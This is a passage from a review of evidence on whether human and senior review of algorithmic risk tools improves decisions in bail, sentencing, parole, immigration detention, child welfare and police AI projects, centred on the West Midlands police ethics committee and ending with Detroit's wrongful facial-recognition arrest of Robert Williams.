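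*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains the selective labels problem, in which the person making the decision also determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Leaving detained people out of the comparison doesn't solve the problem, because judges don't choose whom to detain at random. Police records have the same gap whenever an officer rejects an alert and doesn't stop the person.

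### Bail judges against the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. A tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

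The comparison has four steps:

1. Cases reach the judges on a shift more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them.
2. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people that judge released. They extend the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone.
3. They repeat this for the defendants below each risk score, which gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at different release rates.
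4. They compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency, so a judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will do exactly as well as the algorithm.

On average, the misconduct rate among people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a rule that released people at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

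The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people whom judges released, but the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have missed court or been arrested again, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct from 13.2 to about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants.

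About 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, though the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. An agency that tracked only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the tool ignored. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money.

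After the weaker judges heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed.

Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group. This difference would matter for senior review in policing if it were real, but the researchers tested several characteristics of only 62 judges, so one such result could easily arise by chance. Years of experience made no significant difference.

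The judges may have pursued aims that the study did not measure, although the law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still underperformed the algorithm. The main results also depend on extending a trend beyond the data. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the most favourable assumption about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

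Public scrutiny did not improve the decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the election.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

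In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff used a tool called the Public Safety Assessment to calculate risk scores for people at their first hearing after arrest. Staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The recommendation was either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return.

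*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. Giving the judge the score had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what people did after release. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences.

In a later analysis of nearly the same data, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, including in cases where the judge had not seen it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 24% of those where the judge had. On balance, seeing the recommendation changed only about six decisions in every 100. Most of the apparent overrides in the second group were probably decisions the judge would have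 made anyway.

The recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, meaning those that required bail from someone who would have attended court and not offended without it, or released someone who went on to offend or miss court. There was also no clear evidence that the judge could tell which recommendations to override.

The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, especially on non-white arrestees. Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of error is. When the aim was to prevent missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. When the aim was to prevent violent crime, the judge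 was preferable even if unnecessary cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad.

These results differ from those of Angelova and colleagues, whose judges did worse than the algorithm. The two places used different tools, and the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm set to release the same share of people, so they tested only which people it would choose. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, with a threshold for cash bail that was stricter than the judge's. A tool can rank people well but have too strict a threshold. Reviewers can then do some good by overriding many of its harsher recommendations, although moving the threshold would achieve much the same with less work.

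The final report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the score changed some decisions without changing outcomes. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, release without payment fell from 58% to 45% when the score was available. But overall, 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the group without. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

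Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the tool was not very good at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones in this county, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of arrestees from offending or missing court. If so, even a perfect reviewer of bail decisions could have prevented very little misconduct.

### Overrides with another purpose

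Virginia introduced a risk score in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. It recommended the lowest-risk quarter for diversion, which meant probation or another alternative to jail, or a shorter jail term instead of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) analysed the state's felony sentencing records from around that time.

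The first comparison was between people just on either side of the diversion threshold, who were otherwise much alike. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The second comparison was between eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the state adopted the score. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but overall incarceration did not change, and there was no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

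This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who had high scores since youth is one of the best predictors of crime. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

These overrides look like mistakes if reoffending is the only measure, but the judges may have understood the risk and decided that the defendants' youth mattered more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame. Simulations in the 2024 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper show that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A police force would need to define what its officers were meant to achieve before it could judge their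 overrides.

Incarceration and average sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia introduced a separate score for them, even though the score could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have made leniency less politically risky for them.

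### Stricter and more lenient parole

In Georgia, software scores people on parole from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, but an officer can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were near the boundary between two levels. Powell worked for the state department that supervised them.

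| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the software | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| More lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

Officers chose different kinds of people for stricter and more lenient overrides, so the raw percentages don't show what effect the overrides had. Assamidanov and Powell therefore estimated the effects from differences between officers, much as Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges. They concluded that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and the more lenient ones had no significant effect. Their conclusion depends on Georgia having assigned people to officers at random.

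The finding is encouraging for human discretion, but it may reflect the effect of supervision more than the officers' judgement. If closer supervision reduces offending for nearly everyone near a boundary, officers would get the same benefit by choosing people at random. The study would show that officers had spotted something the software missed only if it found that supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same scores. The more lenient overrides may be more useful, since they saved staff time without a detectable increase in arrests.

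### When a supervisor can overrule the override

The US immigration agency ICE has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to help decide whom to detain. An officer considers the tool's recommendation, and a supervisor can overrule the officer. The tool was supposed to reduce detention, but Koulish and Evans (2022) describe its history as one of "manipulation, subversion, and bias".

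Officers overrode nearly 22% of recommendations from ICE's risk assessment tool in the first year, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the rate fell to 7.6%. Koulish and Calvo (2021), in *The Human Factor*, describe how officers' disagreements with the scores contributed to more punitive scoring rules. The override rate may therefore have fallen because ICE changed the tool to match its officers' judgments, rather than because officers came to trust a better tool.

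In 2015, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release on bond, according to The Intercept (2020). On 5 June 2017, it removed the option to recommend release at all, after which the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed the tool to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

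*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compares decisions shortly before and after the change in the software. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Supervisors therefore made it harder for officers to resist the change.

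The evidence from courts is mixed. Dyevre's review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Hausman also cites Albright's finding that changing a tool's recommendations can have large effects on bail decisions.

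Judges still override recommendations to detain far more often than ICE officers do. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow the tool more closely because they lack judges' independence. Police officers also work in a hierarchy, so they may respond to a changed recommendation more like ICE officers than like judges. The wording may matter too. Albright distinguishes a prediction of risk from a recommendation about what to do about that risk.

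Hausman's study measures release decisions but not whether the people released later absconded or committed crimes, so it cannot show how many of the supervisors' decisions were right. The study does show that an agency can move an escalation threshold by editing software, without announcing a new policy or changing anyone's formal powers.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. A tool scores the risk to the child using hundreds of items from public records. For the highest scores, the rules called for an investigation unless a supervisor approved an override.

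After the county introduced the tool, a fault made it miscalculate some of the inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

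This is some of the best field evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors, because nobody planted the errors and the staff were doing their normal work. They had heard the call and could look up the underlying records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family, which a police officer who sees only a score could not do. But the result shows only how staff responded to bad scores and doesn't establish whether children were safer. If staff wrongly decide against investigating, the harm to the child may never reach the county's records, which is the selective labels problem again.

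The supervisors' effect is also unclear. They may have stopped some careless overrides, or having to ask them may have discouraged some good ones. The Allegheny rule required approval to disregard the tool's output, whereas most proposals for senior review in policing would require approval to act on it. If a constable needed a sergeant's permission to reject a face match, but not to stop the person, the rule could lead to more wrongful stops.

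The city that Angelova and colleagues studied had a similar rule before the bail hearing. A pretrial services officer could advise the judge to depart from the tool's recommendation only with a supervisor's approval. Officers did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The figures leave out requests that supervisors refused, so they don't show whether supervisors favoured requests to recommend detention or officers rarely made any others.

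### Leniency, severity and race

Some officials override mainly towards leniency and others mainly towards severity. The table shows how often officials rejected each kind of recommendation. The figures for Virginia and immigration come from Hausman, and those for Dane County cover only cases in which the judge saw the score.

| Setting | Tool recommended leniency, official was harsher | Tool recommended severity, official was more lenient |
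|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Bail, Dane County | 11% | 48% |
| Sentencing, Virginia | 57% | 27% |
| Immigration detention, before June 2017 | Well over half | Virtually never |

Bail judges in both places rejected about half of the harsher recommendations and few of the lenient ones. ICE officers did the reverse, so they used overrides almost entirely to detain more people. Where the tool's threshold is set affects these rates, because officials will reject more of the harsher recommendations if a tool makes too many of them. But the contrast is too large to ignore when someone cites the right to override as a safeguard for people the tool flags.

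The effects of overrides on racial disparities also vary. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release rates among defendants with the same risk of misconduct than the algorithm did, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer. In Dane County, the judge imposed less unnecessary bail on non-white arrestees than the algorithm would have. Caseworkers' overrides may also reduce racial disparities in child welfare.

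In Virginia, the score had no detectable effect on statewide racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. One reason was that judges there were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. In Georgia, 65% of the people whom officers moved to stricter supervision were black, compared with 57% of those for whom officers followed the software. The first group also had more convictions for violence, which may explain some of the difference. Hausman's data did not include race.

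An agency checking its own overrides should therefore count the harsher and more lenient ones separately for each group. If officers were harsher with 50 black suspects and more lenient with 50 white ones, the totals would show only 100 overrides and no change in average severity. Many agencies may not yet have the records to do this. After testing the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) recommended that officials clarify the override procedure and monitor how often people used it and how it affected decisions.

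## What the records of review boards show

Courts and detention agencies record overrides in individual cases. A review board can change a tool before it affects anyone, but its influence is harder to measure because there is rarely a comparable police force using the same tool without a board. The evidence is mostly minutes, briefing papers and participants' recollections.

The fullest record comes from the West Midlands, which has one of England's largest police forces. In 2019 the area's police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee to advise on the force's AI projects. It was the first specialist committee of its kind in UK policing.

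### How the West Midlands committee works

For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues interviewed 26 people about the committee: ten of its members, six police officers and data staff, and ten people from community groups. They also analysed the published minutes and tried to inspect the tools from six projects they had chosen, but saw the working screens of only one, plus those of a separate tool that forecasts monthly crime levels.

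Marion Oswald, a law professor, led the study and had chaired the committee since it began. Claire Paterson-Young was also a member. Researchers with no direct link to the committee analysed the interviews with its members and the police, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The study does include a good deal of criticism. Most of the community representatives had never heard of the committee, so they could add little about its effect.

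The members are volunteers. They include academics in law, computer science and philosophy, lay people, and representatives of the force and the commissioner. Most projects come from the force's Data Analytics Lab, an in-house team of data scientists. At quarterly meetings the lab presents its projects, sometimes with the officer who will be responsible for using the tool. Members ask questions, discuss the project without the lab present and choose one of six recommendations:

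- A: approve the project
- B: approve it with minor changes
- C: approve it with major changes
- D: reject it
- E: ask for more information before advising
- F: where police have already acted on the lab's findings, continue or change course

The chief constable can ignore any of these. Oswald (2022) pointed out in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* that the committee cannot demand information, start an investigation or audit what happens to its advice. It sees only what the force chooses to submit, so it cannot catch an officer's casual use of a chatbot, such as the use that caused an error in the force's 2025 intelligence on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters.

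### Eleven recommendations

The minutes of the committee's meetings on 1 July 2020 and 12 June 2024 give an idea of how it uses its options (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2020, 2024).

| Recommendation | July 2020 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 0 |
| Approve with minor changes | 1 | 2 |
| Approve with major changes | 2 | 0 |
| Reject | 1 | 0 |
| More information needed | 3 | 2 |

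At two of the 20 meetings it had held by July 2024, the committee rejected one project out of 11 and approved none unchanged. Two meetings are too few to give a reliable rate, but a count of refusals alone would be misleading because the committee most often asked for more information, which can end a weak project, improve it or just delay it.

In July 2020, for example, the lab wanted to predict where knife crime would occur over the next four weeks. Members asked whether officers would use the forecasts to justify section 60 orders, which allow searches without suspicion in a particular area. They also doubted the model would reveal hotspots the police did not already know about. They asked for more information about bias in the data and how officers would use the results. If the lab had come back with a plan for youth work instead of searches, this request for information would have mattered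 more than many approvals with changes.

The choice of category also depends on who makes it. In June 2024 the committee recommended "minor" changes to a project about which questions call handlers should ask victims, but one member put on record that they did not consider the changes minor.

At its July 2020 meeting, the committee had two and a half hours, including a ten-minute break, to consider eight projects. That allowed less than 18 minutes for each, including the private discussion. One needed no advice because the lab had already abandoned it after finding that reports of community tension did not predict violence. The committee complained that many of the projects were similar, and recommended that the lab concentrate on fewer and evaluate those properly before starting more. It also asked to see the legal advice and data protection assessment for every project.

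### The Most Serious Violence project

Only one of the 11 was a rejection. It concerned Most Serious Violence, a project of the National Data Analytics Solution, a programme that the Home Office funded and West Midlands Police led on behalf of several forces. The model was meant to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within 24 months.

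The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes how the model worked. The developers combined crime, custody and intelligence records with measures of how closely a person was linked to people charged with serious violence. They left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce the risk of bias. They trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016.

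In that test, 54% of the people the model flagged in the West Midlands and 74% of those it flagged in West Yorkshire went on to do what it predicted, a measure called precision. The developers thought this level of precision was justifiable because nobody can predict crime with full accuracy. They expected wrong forecasts to waste some resources but to have minimal effect on individual rights, because officers would treat the score as one piece of information among several. In November 2019 they described the project as nearly ready for use.

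Serious armed violence is rare, so a list with more than half its names correct would be far better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on what the police do with the list. Offering a place at a youth club does little harm to someone who was never going to stab anybody, but repeated visits from officers may frighten a family and mark a teenager as dangerous. One police interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that a knock on the door would interfere with a person's private and family life, and recalled the committee "constantly coming back" to say that 54% was not good enough.

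The 54% figure later turned out to be wrong. A March 2020 briefing, which Futurism quotes from a WIRED investigation, reported that a coding error in the definition of the training data had made the project "unviable" in its existing form. The police interviewee said the true precision was much lower.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a set of questions and replies from that spring, records the committee's reaction. One member wrote that an inaccurate model could have led to coercive action against people whom the police had no reasonable basis to suspect, but credited the team with finding the flaw in its own work. Another objected that the team had begun looking for other uses before working out why the first version failed. The committee chose option E and advised the team to consider whether police records could support predictions of violence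 at all, since the records might leave out much of what matters.

The team returned in July 2020 with a different model. One version listed the 100 people with the highest risk, and officers would need a justification beyond the score before acting. Another would help officers choose among people they were already considering, particularly those under 25. The team's representative said there were early signs that this version was more precise than the force's existing method.

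It is right to compare the model with the method officers would otherwise use to pick people. If that method is wrong even more often, a mediocre model might spare some innocent people a visit. But the team had only early indications, and Oswald puts the precision of the reworked model at 38% at best.

The committee voted unanimously to advise rejection. It said the team had not explained how the model would improve decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient or how the force would protect young people from unjust or harmful interventions. It had raised these concerns more than once without a clear answer. One member felt the project was "being pushed forward no matter what".

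Documents from the time show that the team had reported the coding error by March 2020, so the error ended the 54% model, and the vote in July concerned its replacement. Oswald and colleagues instead describe the error as a later discovery and attribute the shelving of the project partly to the committee. The committee's persistent questions about accuracy may have led someone to check the code, but the papers do not record this. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2021) gave another reason for the project being on hold, which was that it included predictive analytics.

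The police never used the model, so whichever of these accounts is right, the public avoided the harm it might have done. The case is weaker evidence that a board can catch a technical fault. Members could question whether the 54% precision reported in their briefing paper was high enough, but they could not tell that the figure was wrong. Someone with access to the code and data had to find the error.

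### Changes and delays

There is better evidence that the committee changed a tool for managing known offenders. Part of the tool predicts whether an offender will move on to high-harm crime within two years. Members worried about including records of stop-and-searches that found nothing, because these may reflect whom officers chose to stop more than who was committing crimes. The lab's briefing papers confirm that it removed those records. A police interviewee said the model was just as accurate without them.

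The committee also asked whether other data in the model could stand in for ethnicity. The lab tested this and concluded that they could not. A member of the lab's staff said that such exchanges don't fundamentally change what the police get. Without the test, though, neither the lab nor the committee would have known whether the model needed changing.

Lab staff said they sometimes warn colleagues who bring them an idea that they would not be prepared to defend it in front of the committee. If the colleagues then redesign or drop the project, the minutes don't record the change, so the published recommendations may understate the committee's effect.

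Other interviewees were less impressed. One committee member said that the lab revised its projects without necessarily solving the problems, because it had not really understood the advice. The lab's staff complained that they were not in the room when the committee reached its view, so they had to work out its reasoning from the minutes and occasionally addressed the wrong concern. Oswald and colleagues recommend inviting the lab back at the end of each meeting to hear the reasons. This would be an easy way to test whether better explanations lead to better revisions.

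A police interviewee complained that the committee had too much influence. The interviewee said finished products were sitting unused because staff were waiting for permission they did not need, and called this "just wrong" because the decision belongs to the chief constable. Another interviewee said that when a model involved drones, committee members questioned whether the police should use drones at all, although the chief constable had already decided that they should.

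This testimony is hard to reconcile with Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* (2024), which reports that the committee did not impede operational policing. If tools went unused while staff waited, the committee slowed the police down, at least in those cases. An advisory body can also gain something close to a veto when staff are reluctant to proceed without its approval. The delay may have protected people from a bad tool or deprived victims of a good one, but the study does not identify the products.

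The dispute about drones has no easy solution either. Members cannot judge whether an intrusion is proportionate without asking what the drones are for, and that soon leads to questions about police strategy. The chief constable is entitled to disregard their view on strategy, but telling them not to express it would make their advice incomplete.

### Projects that did not come back

Several committee members said they rarely learned what happened after a project went live. One doubted that the committee ever returned to an approved project to see whether the police were targeting the wrong people. A member of the lab's staff could not recall any specific requirement to go back. The tracker of projects and recommendations was incomplete, and the public had no systematic record of whether the force had followed the advice.

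The offender management tool shows why this matters. Oswald and colleagues give the lab's figures for September 2021 to April 2022:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all classifications that were correct (accuracy) | 92% |
| Share of people who moved to high-harm crime whom the model flagged (sensitivity) | 75% |
| Share of people who did not whom the model left unflagged (specificity) | 93% |
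| Share of flagged people who moved to high-harm crime (precision) | 38% |

Together, these figures imply that about 54 in every 1,000 offenders moved on to high-harm crime. The model would have flagged about 107 of the 1,000, 41 correctly and 66 wrongly, and missed about 13 who did move on to such crime. Its accuracy was 92%, lower than the roughly 95% that a model flagging nobody would have achieved. When the outcome is rare, a model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still produce many false flags.

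Precision had fallen since the first tests. The committee received the relevant reports in November 2022, but the minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the fall. The same committee had found 54% unacceptable for the violence model. There may be good reasons for the difference, since the lab's evaluation suggested that offender managers seldom used this part of the tool, and a rebuilt version had much better precision in early results. But members may also have missed the significance of a number in a long technical paper.

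Even a change that the lab has made can later be reversed. The original version of the offender management tool used data about people the police had charged, partly because that seemed more ethical. In 2022 the lab's evaluation recommended adding data about people who had only been suspects, and the committee was still debating this in June 2024.

The lab argued that charge data misses some dangerous people, particularly in domestic abuse cases where the victim withdraws support. Offender managers already looked at suspect data, and in two case studies including that data would have raised the person's score earlier. The tool would score more people if it used suspect data but, according to the lab, fewer people would have the very highest scores. Several members objected that someone who had never faced a charge could receive a harm score, contrary to the presumption of innocence, and that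 the change might worsen existing disparities.

The committee chose option E and asked for a check to ensure nobody could come under offender management on suspect data alone. Two members said they could not ethically approve the project. An officer who read only the letter E would not know that the committee was split over a question of principle, which more information might not settle.

Relations between the committee and the force had been strained that spring. *Ethics Committee* (2024), the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's minutes of a meeting on 27 March, lists no member of the force among those present. The Information Commissioner's Office had reprimanded the force over data protection, but the force questioned whether it needed to discuss this with the committee when it was already reporting to internal auditors. The committee had also published a presentation marked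 "official sensitive" about a voice recognition project, and a press story followed. Members agreed on a new procedure for checking papers before publication.

That procedure would avoid embarrassment, but it could also encourage presenters to leave out anything awkward. A published record is useful to outsiders only if the force is still willing to be candid in it.

At the same meeting, members noted that the person presenting a project was often the only one who heard the recommendations, which could be lost when that person changed jobs. They recommended that the lab return before any project went live and that the committee set a date for each update.

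### The panel since the study

The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes updated terms of reference and regular meetings with senior staff. Publishing an annual report was one of Oswald and colleagues' recommendations.

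Its clearest example of the panel's influence is Andi-Esra, an AI chatbot that now answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. The panel considered the chatbot several times. Members worried that callers might think they were talking to a person, so the force had the chatbot tell callers that they were not. Members also asked what would happen if a caller had trouble with the language or should have dialled 999, and later designs let callers bypass the chatbot and reach a human.

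These specific changes match specific objections, so it is plausible that the panel influenced them. The force might have made them anyway, since the problems are fairly obvious. According to the annual report, the chatbot helped the force become one of the best in the country at answering calls, but answering speed does not measure how many callers gave up or how quickly an urgent call reached a person.

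The West Midlands panel could only advise, but it examined the force's chatbot repeatedly. Toronto's board had binding powers but no vote on TNET, a similar assistant that the police rated low-risk and that never came before the board.

The panel also discussed Video Analytics, which searches footage for objects. Members suggested restricting it to serious crimes, to prevent mass surveillance and protect the right to protest. According to the annual report, their concerns contributed to the policy on its use. The report does not include the policy's wording, so it is unclear from the report whether the restriction was adopted.

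The force has not yet resolved the committee's concerns about a model that estimates who will commit or suffer serious harm after a stalking or harassment case. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023) recorded that members were worried about false positives and false negatives. Members also questioned the plan's assumption that the Stalking Triage Clinic would consistently spot the model's mistakes. Green found the same assumption behind many human oversight policies, and here the committee challenged it before the tool was in use.

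In March 2024 the lab had no update on the model. In 2024/25 the committee was still concerned about accuracy and asked to see the project again after further development. Unlike most projects in the record, this one has stayed under review for more than a year, though the delay could be due to the committee's questions or to the difficulty of predicting stalking.

The annual report has no table of recommendations and outcomes. Oswald and colleagues had asked for a record of the advice given on each project and the effect of that advice, so that the public would not have to rely on selected examples. An organisation describing its own panel is likely to give only favourable examples, so a list that included rejected advice would be more convincing.

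The panel may soon lose its sponsor, because the government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners when their terms end in May 2028. Their duties would pass to elected mayors or, in areas without one, to boards led by councils. The West Midlands has a mayor, who would take over the commissioner's duties there. An attempt to give the mayor these powers failed in 2024, after the commissioner won a court case over the lack of proper public consultation.

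The commissioner's office provides the panel's secretariat, and the panel has no budget or legal existence of its own. If commissioners are abolished, a mayor could keep the panel, merge it with another body or let it lapse, unless new legislation protects it. The force could take it over, but then the chief constable would control the appointments, agenda and minutes of the body that reviews the force's projects. A mayor with a larger staff might give the panel the resources to follow projects after launch.

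### Boards with other powers

In Oakland, California, the Privacy Advisory Commission also only advises, but the city's 2018 surveillance ordinance requires the police to consult it. They must submit an impact report and a proposed policy before they ask the city council to approve a surveillance technology. The commission can recommend approval, changes or rejection. If it takes longer than 90 days, the police can go to the council without its recommendation. The police must also report each year on the technologies they use, and the commission can advise the council to end or change that use.

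San Diego adopted a similar arrangement in 2022. The following year, its Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the council reject a police plan for cameras and number plate readers on street lights, but the council approved it. This is the clearest test of advisory power in any of these places, because the council had to choose between the board's advice and a system the police wanted to use.

New Zealand Police appointed a panel of outside experts after staff tried the facial recognition service Clearview AI in 2020 without the commissioner's knowledge. As in the West Midlands, the panel advises on new technologies but the police make the decision.

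| Board | How a tool reaches it | Who decides | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands | The force submits it | Chief constable | No clear rule for return when Oswald and colleagues studied it |
| Oakland | Police must submit surveillance technology | City council | Annual report |
| San Diego | Police must submit surveillance technology | City council | Annual report |
| Toronto | Chief must submit tools rated moderate or high | The board | Report within 15 months of full deployment |

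The city councils in Oakland and San Diego have to vote in public, whereas the chief constable in the West Midlands can reject the panel's advice privately. A public vote may make a board harder to ignore, although it evidently did not prevent this in San Diego.

Refusal counts would not be comparable across these boards. Oakland's commission reviews mostly surveillance equipment that the police want to buy or use, while the West Midlands committee saw many half-formed ideas that the lab might have abandoned anyway. A board that receives weaker proposals will probably refuse more, and one whose members help shape a policy in advance may refuse almost none.

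### Power, timing and follow-up

The West Midlands committee had no binding power, but the lab removed stop-and-search data and the force redesigned its chatbot without being compelled. The force gave up little by making these changes. The record contains no case in which the committee rejected a working tool that the chief constable badly wanted. San Diego had such a case, and the board lost. A veto is probably most valuable in those rare conflicts, so it will look unnecessary in a record made up mainly of cooperation.

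Early involvement is a better explanation. The chatbot's developers could still change it when members raised their concerns, and the stop-and-search records were one input to a model the lab was still refining. The violence project's team brought it to the committee in November 2019 with a finished test result and plans to go live. They answered the objections with reassurances until the coding error forced them to start again.

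A committee that sees a project early may have little to assess. In July 2020 the committee asked for more information about three early-stage projects, largely because nobody could yet say what officers would do with the results. It could comment on the data and the aims but could not yet decide about harm. Early review therefore works best when the project has to come back before launch, a step the West Midlands lacked.

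Some of the apparent benefit of early review may be ordinary redesign, because developers find early projects easier to change whether or not a board is involved. To check this, researchers could save each proposal before the first board meeting and compare it with the version that goes live. People who do not know what the board advised could then judge which changes reduced the risk of harm. Doing the same for similar projects that no board had seen would show how many of those changes developers make unprompted.

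Follow-up explains less of the committee's recorded influence because there was so little of it, but it matters more for whether a change lasts. The lab's proposal to add suspect data came back to the committee, so members had a chance to object. A less visible change to a tool already in use might not have come back.

Even complete records of advice and redesign would not show how the tools affect people. The West Midlands papers do not report how many people officers visited because of a score, how many of those visits were mistaken or whether violence fell. To find out, the force would have to log each time a score contributed to a decision, what officers did next and what they later learned about the person. The committee could then compare those results with the risks it had predicted.

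## Case reports of errors that passed human or senior checks

Police use of AI often leaves a fuller record when it leads to a wrongful arrest, because lawyers can question officers and examiners under oath. The record can show who saw a false match, what else they knew and whether a rule required anyone to approve the next step.

### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

In 2018, a security camera filmed a man stealing watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The state's facial recognition software returned hundreds of possible matches. One was Robert Williams's driving licence photograph, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for Michigan, chose Williams, who was not the thief. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", among other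 features.

Michigan State Police say they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead. Detroit police showed six photographs to a shop employee, who picked Williams. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that the employee was not in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the video. The employee had therefore only repeated the examiner's comparison with fewer faces to choose from, although the choice looked like independent evidence.

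A magistrate then issued an arrest warrant. Williams's lawsuit, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped to bring, alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by omitting information from the application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. If so, the only reviewer outside the police could not tell how weak the identification was.

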